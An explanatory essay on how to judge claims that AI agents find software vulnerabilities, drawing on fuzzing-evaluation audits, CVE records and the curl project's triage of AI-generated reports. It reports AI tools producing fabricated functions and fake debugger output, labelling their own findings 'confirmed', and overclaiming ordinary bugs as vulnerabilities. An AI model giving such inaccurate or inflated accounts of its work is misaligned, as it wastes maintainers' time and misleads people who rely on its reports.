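# Judging claims that AI agents discover new software vulnerabilities

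## What is being claimed, and which standards did fuzzing research develop?

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone cross a security boundary the software should enforce, for instance by reading another user's files or logging in without a password. AI developers, security firms and academic researchers now report that AI agents have found thousands of such defects, some in programs that experts had searched for decades. An agent here is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a file reader, a compiler or a debugger. Most of the reports come from the organisations that build or run the agents, and outsiders can check only part of them because details of unfixed vulnerabilities have to stay private.

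Researchers faced a similar problem with fuzzers, an older family of automated bug finders. For years, the people who built fuzzers published impressive totals. Some of them later examined how those totals were produced, found problems, and wrote standards. Those standards are a good starting point for judging the claims about agents, although they don't apply in full.

A bug is any defect in code, whether or not it affects security. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, called seeds. It picks one, alters it at random and runs the target program on the result. If the run does something new, such as executing a branch of code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the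 altered input to modify again in later rounds. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. A developer can then reproduce the crash with that input, which is among the strongest evidence of a bug.

Some errors cause no crash. For example, a program that reads one byte past the end of an array will often keep running. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a sanitizer, which stops the program and reports the error when it misuses memory.

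Agents work more like a person reading code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic searched open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and either wrote a bug report or reported finding nothing. A scaffold, the software that assigns the model's tasks, runs its tools and filters its output, pointed different runs at different files so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. It then passed each report to a final run of the model, which filtered out the minor ones.

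### From candidate to advisory

A finding passes through several hands before anyone can call it a confirmed vulnerability, and a count means something different at each stage. The running tally that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its own effort makes the stages easy to see. At the start are candidates, meaning crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked. By 2 November 2026 there were 37,966 of them. Next comes triage, in which someone reproduces the problem, works out its cause and judges how serious it is. Outside security firms had triaged 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, to be real. (Anthropic's name for that share is the true positive rate. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.)

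A report then goes to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without a check by the outside firms. Maintainers may accept a report, reject it or never answer. The tally lists 3,635 findings as acknowledged, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that as any response at all, so the figure doesn't show how many reports maintainers accepted. Maintainers had patched 629. The last step is an advisory, a public notice that the flaw exists. Anthropic counted 230 CVE records, which are entries in the public international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. One finding can have both, and some maintainers release a fix without publishing anything.

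A headline could give either 37,966 or 629 as the total for the same work, so readers need to know which stage a total comes from. The small number at the end doesn't mean the other reports are wrong, because patches take a long time to appear.

Coordinated disclosure makes these claims harder to check, because the finder reports a vulnerability privately and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, for example, generally adds a 30-day wait after the patch so that users have time to install it. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, and the team could discuss only the patched ones. For some of the unpatched ones, they published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that a given report existed at the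 time. Readers can't check whether a report is correct until the report itself is published.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Public statements about agents tend to mix three claims: that a particular vulnerability exists, that an agent found a certain number of vulnerabilities, and that the agent is better than some other tool. Carlini and colleagues make all three in one article.

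They describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash machines over the network. One input that triggers the failure, plus an argument that the failure crosses a security boundary, is enough to establish a claim like that. A patch from the maintainers is strong support. It doesn't matter how many runs failed first or how many false alarms the model raised.

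They also write that they have identified thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. For this claim, false alarms, duplicates, already known bugs and bugs with no bearing on security matter a great deal, and more examples don't help much, however striking they are. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not tell how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic has since published the true positive rate, but it is based on about a sixth of the candidates, and these are not a random sample because Anthropic gives priority in triage to the ones that look most serious.

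A claim that one model finds more vulnerabilities than another needs still more evidence. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could produce. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reached the mildest of five grades in 150 to 175 cases and the next grade about 100 times. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in those two grades. All the models had the same targets, as they should, and a gap that wide over so many entry points is unlikely to be luck. But the study counted crashes, and several entry points into one project may lead to the same bug, so the comparison could mislead even if every crash is real.

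### How fuzzing researchers came to doubt their results

The main problems in fuzzing research were in comparisons, because a paper that proposes a new fuzzer has to show that it beats an old one. Klees and colleagues examined 32 such papers, published between 2012 and 2018, and found problems in all of them. They looked at each paper's choice of baseline fuzzer, test programs, measure of success and settings, and at whether the runs were repeated.

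Of the 32 papers Klees and colleagues reviewed, 17 did not state the number of runs per fuzzer, which the reviewers took to mean one. This is a serious gap because fuzzing is random, and two runs on the same program can produce very different results. Of the 15 papers that reported repeated runs, 12 compared averages without indicating the spread and three gave confidence intervals. None of the 32 used a statistical test to check whether its fuzzer's lead could be due to chance. Nineteen used seed files but described them in too little detail for anyone to reconstruct the experiment. The typical paper tested seven real programs, and the choice of programs overlapped very little between papers.

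The measure of success was often the weakest part of the evaluation. Only about a quarter of the papers counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs and used a rule of thumb to discard the ones that looked alike, which can greatly overcount bugs. On one program, nine bug fixes accounted for 57,142 crashes that a popular rule had treated as unique.

A sloppy method can still reach the right answer, so Klees and colleagues ran experiments totaling more than 50,000 hours of processor time to test whether evaluation choices affected the results. They compared AFL, the most common baseline in fuzzing papers, with AFLFast, a published improvement on it. On the small utility nm, with an empty file as the seed, AFLFast produced a median of 1,239 crashes in 24 hours, against AFL's 448. With a small valid file as the seed, the medians were 24 and 23. With three other seed files, AFLFast was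 ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24, by 14 crashes to 8, and both differences were statistically significant. Two honest teams could therefore have published opposite conclusions about the same fuzzers on the same program, depending on the seed files and run length they chose.

(These experiments count crashes too, the very measure that Klees and colleagues were warning against. They concede that the swings might be smaller if one counted bugs. They might also be larger, and nobody could tell without doing the work.)

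AFLFast's original result was roughly right but applied less widely than it appeared to. AFLFast did beat AFL on most of the programs in its original evaluation, at least from an empty seed, but it showed no significant advantage on two image and video programs that other papers had used.

The recommendations address these faults. Researchers should run each fuzzer many times and apply a statistical test. They should use a range of test programs with known bugs and score fuzzers on how many of those bugs they find. Code coverage (how much of the program the inputs exercise) should be only a secondary measure. Researchers should also try several well-documented seeds, including an empty one, run each trial for at least 24 hours or justify a shorter time, and plot progress over the whole run. The known bugs matter most here because they provide ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of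 what there was to find.

### What changed by 2024

Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked in *SoK* whether the field had taken the advice. They identified 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software-engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and closely read 150 chosen at random. They found that running times were good but statistical practice was not. Of the 150 papers, 84 ran at least one experiment for 24 hours, and only 40 used runs shorter than 23 hours.

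| Fault | Klees and colleagues, 32 papers | Schloegel and colleagues, 150 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs not stated | 17 (53%) | 21 (14%) |
| No measure of spread or uncertainty | 29 (91%) | 109 (73%) |
| No statistical test | 32 (100%) | 94 (63%) |

The table shows improvement from a very low start, but it gives only a rough idea of the trend because the two samples differ (Klees and colleagues followed citations outward from ten influential papers).

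Some of the statistical tests that researchers did perform included too few runs to be very informative. The usual choice is the Mann–Whitney U test, which is based only on how the results rank, not on the distances between them. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of two fuzzers with three runs each, one covering 1000, 1001 and 1002 units of code and the other 1205, 1207 and 1208. The second is clearly better, but the test cannot show a significant difference. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those ways one group lies entirely above the other, so two equal fuzzers would produce a separation this clean 10% of the time. The customary threshold is 5%, so no result from three runs per fuzzer can be significant. With four runs each, the figure drops to 2 in 70, about 3%, but the difference is significant only if every run of one fuzzer beats every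 run of the other. Twenty-two of the 150 papers used the test with five runs or fewer.

Passing a test of statistical significance isn't enough either. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that any difference becomes significant with enough repetitions, and that only a measure of its size shows whether it matters. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one tool beats a randomly chosen run of the other. Fifteen of the 150 papers reported this measure.

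### CVE records as evidence

The most relevant part of the audit here concerns CVE records, which are an attractive credential and which a researcher can obtain without the maintainers' agreement. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed a total of 662 records. Schloegel and colleagues randomly selected 35 of those 59 papers and traced what had happened to their 339 records.

Developers had acknowledged 145 of the bugs and fixed all but two of them. Maintainers had ignored 69 reports, 14 of them for projects that were long abandoned or hardly used. Another 37 records were invalid, nearly all because the bug was a duplicate or the maintainers had rejected the report. The remaining 88 were still "reserved", which means the number exists but the public entry is blank.

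Schloegel and colleagues conclude that only 43% of the records were valid. That may be a little harsh, because it counts every blank entry as invalid. The share is 58% if the blanks are excluded and 69% if they are all assumed to be valid. Some ignored reports also described real bugs. Maintainers tended to ignore bugs of little use to an attacker, such as memory leaks in programs that run briefly on a user's own machine. But even on the most generous count, nearly a third of the records lacked the maintainers' agreement that there was a problem, which readers would assume a record implies.

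The failures were also concentrated in papers with long lists of claimed records, at least in this sample. Eighteen of the 35 papers claimed only records for bugs that maintainers had since fixed. These papers claimed 67 records in all, fewer than four each on average. The other 17 papers claimed 272 records, an average of 16 each, and maintainers had fixed the bugs behind 76 of them (28%).

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers, and could not fully confirm them. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention on a first reading, so the results don't show how common such problems are. One team's list of 26 CVE records included six for a single bug, which the maintainers never acknowledged. Another team claimed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of major web browsers, but the developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's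 submission deadline. A third reported that its fuzzer covered 16 to 33% more code than its rival, but in the rerun it covered 2 to 12% less. The original comparison seems to have used an outdated version of the rival, which probably explains the difference.

The revised guidelines recommend at least ten runs, statistical tests better suited to small samples, and a measure of the size of the difference. Researchers should publish their code, their seeds and the exact versions they tested. When they look for new bugs, they should choose software that is in active use and maintained, check whether other current fuzzers find the same bugs, and remove duplicates before reporting. They should leave CVE requests to the maintainers where possible, and reviewers shouldn't demand CVE records as proof of impact. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) still presents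 varied real-world test programs, significance tests and a standard measure of effect size as best practice.

### Where the comparison with fuzzers breaks down

Much of this applies directly to agents. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* states that the particular faults Klees and colleagues found are specific to fuzzing, "but the underlying failure is not". Agents' results depend partly on chance, as fuzzers' do. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, and its report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the same request could produce different outcomes on different runs, giving the example of a request that the model sometimes refused. The wording of an agent's task and the design of its scaffold play a similar part to a fuzzer's seed file, and an evaluation should document them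 for the same reason. The 24-hour rule has no exact equivalent for agents, but the concern behind it, that a ranking can flip when the budget grows, presumably still applies when the budget is measured in money or attempts.

For memory errors, even the evidence can be the same as in fuzzing. An agent can usually supply a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the reported failure, and a sanitizer will confirm the error. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent 112 such bugs, found by the earlier Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and that every one proved real.

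But an agent can also produce a report with no crashing input, only an argument in prose that the code is wrong. Anthropic defines a candidate as a "crash or vulnerability hypothesis", which covers both kinds of report. Cloudflare found that a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumber the solid ones. Its scaffold therefore sends each finding to a second agent told to disprove it, and then has another determine whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside. Fuzzing research offers less guidance here because a fuzzer's output begins with a failure that actually occurred, so Klees and colleagues could concentrate on luck and double counting. When an agent reports a flaw without a crash, someone must first establish that the flaw exists. That takes time, and according to *MobileCybench*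 (2026), a test of agents on Android applications, agents now report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them.

Written reports also make double counting harder to detect. Fuzzing researchers found their rules for identifying duplicate crashes unreliable, but those rules could at least mechanically compare which code ran before each crash. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of several models, had to match written reports instead. Models often described the same root cause (the underlying error in the code) in different words or placed it in different files, and some reports combined several causes. The study split the combined reports into single claims before matching them to a reviewed list, and names this matching as the hardest part of enlarging the study. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model may also have read about a bug during its training.

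Some flaws never cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues describe logic bugs, which are gaps between what the code does and what its security model requires, such as a login page that can admit someone without a password. The program runs as written, so fuzzers and sanitizers don't detect the flaw, and the researchers acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check on such findings. Requiring a crash would exclude a class of vulnerability that agents can apparently find and fuzzers have always struggled with. Accepting a written explanation instead means relying entirely on the reviewer's judgment.

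*MobileCybench* takes a middle approach, using executable checks called probes. Each probe tests whether a security property still holds after the agent has done its work. Because a probe encodes the property rather than a particular known bug, it can detect flaws that nobody knew about when it was written. Building and running the benchmark turned up 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which maintainers have confirmed. The approach is labour-intensive, as people wrote and reviewed all 495 probes for the thirteen applications, about 38 per application.

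## Is the finding a real security vulnerability?

Deciding whether a candidate is a vulnerability requires answering five questions. Can another person reproduce the failure? What error in the code causes it? Can an attacker reach that code? Does the result break a security promise that the project makes? How severe is it? An agent can supply much of the evidence for the first three. The fourth depends on what the maintainers have committed to protect, and many accurate AI reports describe failures that break no such promise.

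The best public record of this process comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, as Brockmeier reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). Under its disclosure policy, curl publishes every security report after dealing with it, even the wrong ones. Most of the figures below come from Stenberg, an overloaded maintainer with firm opinions about AI reports, but outsiders can check many of the figures against the published reports.

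### The steps of triage

When a report arrives, curl's security team first tries to establish that the problem exists. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how team members read the claims, run any code the reporter sent and ask follow-up questions, which takes between a few hours and several days. The best evidence is a proof-of-concept input or short program that anyone with a copy of curl can run. Stenberg points out that if the reporter doesn't provide one, the maintainers have to write it themselves to test the fix.

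Someone other than the reporter has to run the proof of concept. In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" with a proof of concept and debugger output. According to Brockmeier, the function described in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fabricated. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

The next task is to find the root cause. A patch is a good test of an explanation, since the failure should stop once someone corrects the supposed error. The curl team drafts a patch early, partly to check its own understanding. Agents often propose patches too, but a patch can rest on a misunderstanding of what the code is for. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives an example from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that sign up. One report proposed a patch that would have replaced correct code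 with the flaw the report warned about.

To show that an attacker can reach the flaw, a reviewer traces a path to it from something the attacker controls, such as data from a server, and looks for checks along the way that would block the attack. An outside reviewer can do most of this, as can a second agent, as in Cloudflare's scaffold. Whether an attacker can reach the flaw may have little to do with the faulty code itself. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, accurately reported a security flaw in an old login feature of curl. The feature turned out to be broken for other reasons, so nobody could reach the flaw, and it got no CVE record. Stenberg attributed this to "sheer luck", and the project removed the feature.

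Whether a bug is a vulnerability also depends on what the project promises. curl's policy lists many problems that it does not treat as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, failures that occur only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way, and harm that follows from tricking a user into typing a dangerous command. A bug that only lets a malicious server crash curl usually doesn't count either, because such a server can already stall or flood a transfer and applications have to cope with crashes anyway. So a crash that any tester can reproduce may still fall outside curl's definition. Other projects promise more. The OpenBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues described also crashed machines, which is a serious failure for an operating system.

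Maintainers are the main authority on this step because they decide what the software is supposed to guarantee, but their judgment can be challenged. The curl project, for example, issues CVE records for its own software, but a reporter who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE, the non-profit that administers the CVE catalogue. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes the project's first such appeal, over a bug in how curl checked certificates. The maintainers had fixed the bug but thought it could do harm only under a chain of very unlikely conditions. MITRE agreed with them after more than four months and three rounds of questions.

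Some cases are close enough that maintainers change their minds. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg mentions confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then retracting it as "just a bug".

The last step is to judge severity. curl uses four levels, from low to critical, based on how hard the flaw is to trigger, how common the necessary settings are and how much damage could follow. An agent can demonstrate the worst outcome, but someone also has to judge how likely it is in ordinary use. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a memory error in curl that could, at worst, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and gave the flaw its first high rating since October 2023. The team did not rate it critical because an attack would need many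 specific conditions to hold at once and would most likely end in a crash.

The maintainers can't see how each user has set up curl, so a user may reasonably rate a flaw differently. But outsiders who don't know the code can badly misjudge its severity. Stenberg describes a 2024 flaw that news sites had already reported as "critical" when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut its score to 3.4 out of 10.

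### The Mythos report on curl

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview, and Stenberg accepted. He never received it, so someone who already had access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report on 6 May 2026. Stenberg later published the report under his username, bagder, as *curl security review log* (2026). It lists five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

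The curl team spent some hours on the five "confirmed" findings and accepted one as a vulnerability, at low severity. They classed three as false positives, because the library's API documentation already described the shortcomings, and the other as an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg calls the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since only the AI had confirmed anything.

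The mistakes are interesting because the report sets out a fairly strict standard of proof, under the heading "no false positives". Before the agent could list a finding, it had to show that:

- the dangerous value comes from the network, a file or a user;
- no earlier check in the code stops it;
- the variable's type doesn't rule the bad case out;
- a normal build includes the code and can reach it;
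- the consequence is specific, such as a write of a stated size past the end of a named buffer.

These conditions cover cause and reachability well, but none requires checking whether the project has already told users to expect the behaviour. The report sets aside four real bugs because curl's policy excludes them, so the agent did take some account of curl's promises. It seems to have handled the documentation of individual library functions less well.

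A working demonstration didn't prove that a finding was a vulnerability either. The report describes successful demonstrations for two of the five findings and relies on reading the code for the others. The maintainers accepted only one of the five, so at least one of the demonstrated failures was not a vulnerability by their standards.

One real vulnerability out of five claimed looks poor, though five findings are far too few to estimate a rate from. The rest of the report, which described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, was much better. Stenberg praised the explanations and found "barely any false positives", although he saw no great advance over the AI tools curl had used before. If nearly all of those twenty bugs hold up, more than four-fifths of the reported findings were genuine defects, but only about one in 25 was a vulnerability. The agent was much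 better at finding bugs than at judging which ones matter for security.

### How the reports to curl changed

In 2025 a large share of the reports that curl received were worthless. Stenberg told a conference on 1 February 2026 that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did. He suspected that money was the reason. curl paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one, and it cost almost nothing to have a chatbot write an alarming report. The project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. It finally ended the bounty on 1 February. Stenberg estimated that the programme had by then paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

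Good AI-assisted reports were arriving in the same months. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* describes a week with six reports, of which two were obvious junk and one was real. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication.

The junk reports then mostly stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, and by late April the team was again confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, close to the old one in six. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and more of the unconfirmed ones described real bugs. In one fairly typical week that month, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted that good reports still tended to describe ordinary bugs or, in several cases, unclear documentation.

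Better tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty does. Stenberg's first impression, three days after his talk, was that stopping the payments might not make much difference. An audience member at the talk had seen a sixfold or greater rise in such reports at a project that had never paid for any. When Stenberg asked around in April, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same rise in volume and quality. Still, the timing fits the end of the bounty, and the loss of the reward may have driven off some of the least careful reporters.

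Invented reports haven't vanished. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026* mentions a researcher whom an AI had "grossly misled". But by October Stenberg considered them practically gone, and the problem was now the number of reports that deserved a proper answer. The team had taken July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* records about ten new reports a day over several days, compared with one every 20 hours in April.

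Three releases between June and October fixed 50 vulnerabilities from the flood of reports: 18 in the first, 10 in the second (by Stenberg's count) and 22 in the third.

### Why accurate reports can have a low confirmation rate

In November 2026, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 reports at once, each claiming a vulnerability. Anthropic itself rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all, and the remaining report had the problem backwards.

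The table compares these results with the Mythos report and the reports that curl received earlier in 2026. The first row is approximate because it combines the 15–16% confirmation rate from April with Stenberg's later estimate that about 43% of the year's reports were "just a bug". The last column in that row is the remainder.

| Findings claimed as vulnerabilities | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
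|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming reports, earlier in 2026 | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| Mythos report, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |

By confirmation rate, OSS Scanner did worse than the average reporter. By the share of reports that identified a real problem, it did much better, with 91% against roughly 58%. Stenberg's verdict was that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". (Anthropic's true positive rate, which also counts bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, seems closer in kind to the 91% than to the 11%.)

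Part of the explanation is that agents find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg's conference slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". He has also said that human reporters have the same trouble, so agents may not be unusually bad at it. They may make more of these mistakes just because they report many more bugs.

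The confirmation rate also depends on the condition of the code. People have fuzzed, audited and reviewed curl for years, so the easy vulnerabilities are mostly gone, while minor defects remain in rarely used features and odd combinations of settings. An agent that found every remaining bug in curl, described each one accurately and labelled them all vulnerabilities would have a low confirmation rate, because few of those bugs have security consequences. The same agent might have a much higher rate on a neglected project.

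An average also hides large differences between reporters. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the security firm AISLE, whose engineers used their AI tools on curl for about a year, with 35 published CVE records, more than any other group or person has found in curl. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the curl team treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The other 21 were not necessarily wrong.

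The curl team has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. In October 2026 it began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, and Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that he would reject more of them when they don't hurt any actual users. By November the team was setting aside some far-fetched problems that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Some of the fall from 15% to 11% may therefore come from stricter judging. Outsiders can at least watch the judging now, because each report starts with a public label meaning "assess" and anyone can argue for or against the team's decision.

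The confirmation rate alone doesn't distinguish a tool that invents problems from one that exaggerates them. In 2025, only a few per cent of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and reports contained fabricated functions and fake debugger output. In November 2026, 11% were confirmed, but nearly all the reports were accurate. The rate also doesn't show how valuable the best finding is. Two months before it sent the 45 mostly trivial reports, the same service had found curl's worst flaw in three years.

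### Should real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities count?

curl's maintainers often agree that the code is wrong but reject the label "vulnerability". They usually fix such bugs. Of the 41 real problems in the OSS Scanner batch, they had dealt with 30 within two weeks. Sometimes, though, they agree that there is a flaw and leave it alone. In autumn 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes. The rest included some false positives, but also many minor issues that they didn't think worth changing.

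There is a good case for crediting the tool with these findings. If the code is wrong, the tool was right about it, and whether anyone repairs it depends on the maintainers' time and priorities. Verdicts also shift for reasons unrelated to the tool. A far-fetched flaw that received a CVE record in spring might have been classed as "just a bug" by November. Maintainers can't see how every application uses their library, so a problem that looks harmless to them could matter to somebody else. If someone had repaired the broken login feature without noticing the flaw, attackers could have reached it.

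The argument against counting such findings as vulnerabilities is that readers take "vulnerability" to mean something an attacker can use. Stenberg complains of agents that try strange sequences of calls and combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would make those calls, or an application that did would hit the problem every time and its developers would notice at once. He calls the number of possible combinations "almost infinite", so a tool credited for each oddity can keep raising its score for as long as someone pays for the computing time.

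Vulnerability reports create work for other people. Each report to curl takes the maintainers hours or days to assess, whatever the outcome, and every CVE record for curl sets off work in security teams around the world. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by the firm Contrast Security for a scan of one company's application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before anyone fixed anything. Contrast Security has a commercial interest in this subject, but the arithmetic is simple, and curl's maintainers take longer than half an hour to assess a report.

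Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. If maintainers accept a report as a bug but not as a vulnerability, it is a success for a tool that claims to find bugs, even if nobody fixes it. For a tool that claimed a vulnerability, the same report is a false alarm, though a much less damaging one than a report about a function that doesn't exist. AISLE, for example, counted five CVE records and 24 other code changes in curl as 29 "valid findings". That is a reasonable total for defects, but it shouldn't be reported as 29 vulnerabilities.

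## How many different bugs were found?

A bug count can be too high even if every bug in it is real, because the same bug may be counted many times. Deduplication means grouping the crashes or reports that come from one bug so that the bug counts once. This is difficult because tools detect failures, which don't correspond one-to-one with bugs.

One bug can make a program fail on many inputs. Suppose a program reserves space for a file name of 64 characters and never checks the length. Every longer name overruns the space, so a fuzzer that has found one such name can produce thousands more by changing its letters. The failures may look different, since the program might crash at once or continue with damaged data and crash somewhere else.

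Different bugs can also produce failures that look identical. Most programs use a few shared routines for jobs such as copying memory. If two unrelated parts of a program pass bad data to the same routine, the program crashes in the same place both times, even though the routine has no bug.

### Grouping crashes by appearance

The fuzzer AFL groups crashes by coverage profile, a record of the code each run executed. AFL calls a crash unique if the run made a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier crashing run had made, or skipped a jump that every earlier crashing run had made. Klees and colleagues show that this method can easily count one bug as two. In their example, a program takes one of two branches depending on whether its input begins with "a", then crashes either way. The program has one bug, but AFL would record two unique crashes.

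A stack hash instead uses the call stack, the list of functions in progress when the program crashed. If `save` called `copy` and `copy` crashed, `copy` is at the top of the stack and `save` is just below it. The method takes the top few entries, usually three to five, and turns them into a short code. Crashes with the same code count as one bug, on the theory that the functions nearest the failure have the most to do with it. Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed, seven used coverage profiles and seven used stack hashes.

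ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on a large scale, combines the top stack entries with the type of crash, such as a read past the end of a buffer, to form a signature. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, uses a similar signature made up of the type of fault and up to three function names, excluding functions that belong to the sanitizer or the system libraries. A crash counts only if it produces the same signature in three runs. The benchmark uses this signature because it is stable, but the paper acknowledges that a bug the program can reach by several routes may count several times. It accurately labels its results "distinct crash signatures".

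Such a signature can split one bug and merge two at the same time, as in an invented photo program with two bugs. `load` sometimes records a picture as larger than it is, and `rotate` makes a similar mistake when it turns a picture on its side. Both functions finish normally. The program crashes later, when the function `copy` tries to read pixels that don't exist.

| What the user does | Function with the bug | Crash type | Top three functions on the stack |
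|---|---|---|---|
| Loads a damaged file and displays it | `load` | Read past end of buffer | `copy`, `draw`, `display` |
| Loads a damaged file and prints it | `load` | Read past end of buffer | `copy`, `render`, `print` |
| Rotates a good picture and displays it | `rotate` | Read past end of buffer | `copy`, `draw`, `display` |

There are two signatures and two bugs, so the total happens to be right, but the groups are wrong. The `load` bug appears under both signatures, and the `rotate` bug shares one of them. A developer who examined one crash from each group might pick two that come from `load`, fix that function, and never learn about `rotate`. Comparing only the top function would put all three crashes in one group. Comparing more functions wouldn't identify the cause either, because `load` and `rotate` have already left the stack by the time the program crashes.

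### Using patches to find the true number

To measure how badly these methods miscount, Klees and colleagues used fixes that developers had already made to identify which crashes shared a cause. If two inputs both crash a program and a single bug fix stops both crashes, the inputs triggered the same bug.

The researchers got their crashes by running AFL and AFLFast on an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that turns the coded function names in compiled programs back into readable ones. Developers had worked on cxxfilt for years since then. The researchers built 812 versions, one for each later change to its source files, and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on every version, for more than 46 million runs. They included sanitizers in every version, because an unrelated change can hide a crash without fixing the memory error behind it. They then read each change that had stopped a crash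 to check that it fixed only one bug. One change was a batch imported from another copy of the program, and they split it into five.

Nine bug fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, so by their calculation coverage profiles had overstated the number of bugs more than 6,300 times. Stack hashes, using the top three functions, did much better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, an overcount of 66 times. (Both figures pool many separate runs. AFL compared crashes only within a run, so the same kind of crash could count as unique again in the next one, and the overcount in a single run would be smaller.)

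The amount of overcounting varied widely between bugs. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes and had 362 different stack hashes, while another caused 568 crashes that all had the same hash. Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, and no run found all nine. A fuzzer could therefore greatly raise its crash count by triggering the same three bugs repeatedly.

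Counting "unique" crashes inflated AFLFast's score more than AFL's, which distorted the comparison between them. AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL, a gap that would arise by chance about once in ten billion times if the two fuzzers were equal. It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). A paper that counted crashes would have reported a decisive win for AFLFast, although the evidence that it found more bugs was only suggestive.

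Stack hashes also lost bugs. About 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could miss a bug. One of the nine bugs caused just two crashes, and both had hashes that other bugs shared. Klees and colleagues found five cases in which a bug's only crash shared its hash with another bug, so deduplication would have discarded the evidence for it. This is worse for the software's users than overcounting, because developers can still fix a bug counted 300 times but won't look for one merged into another.

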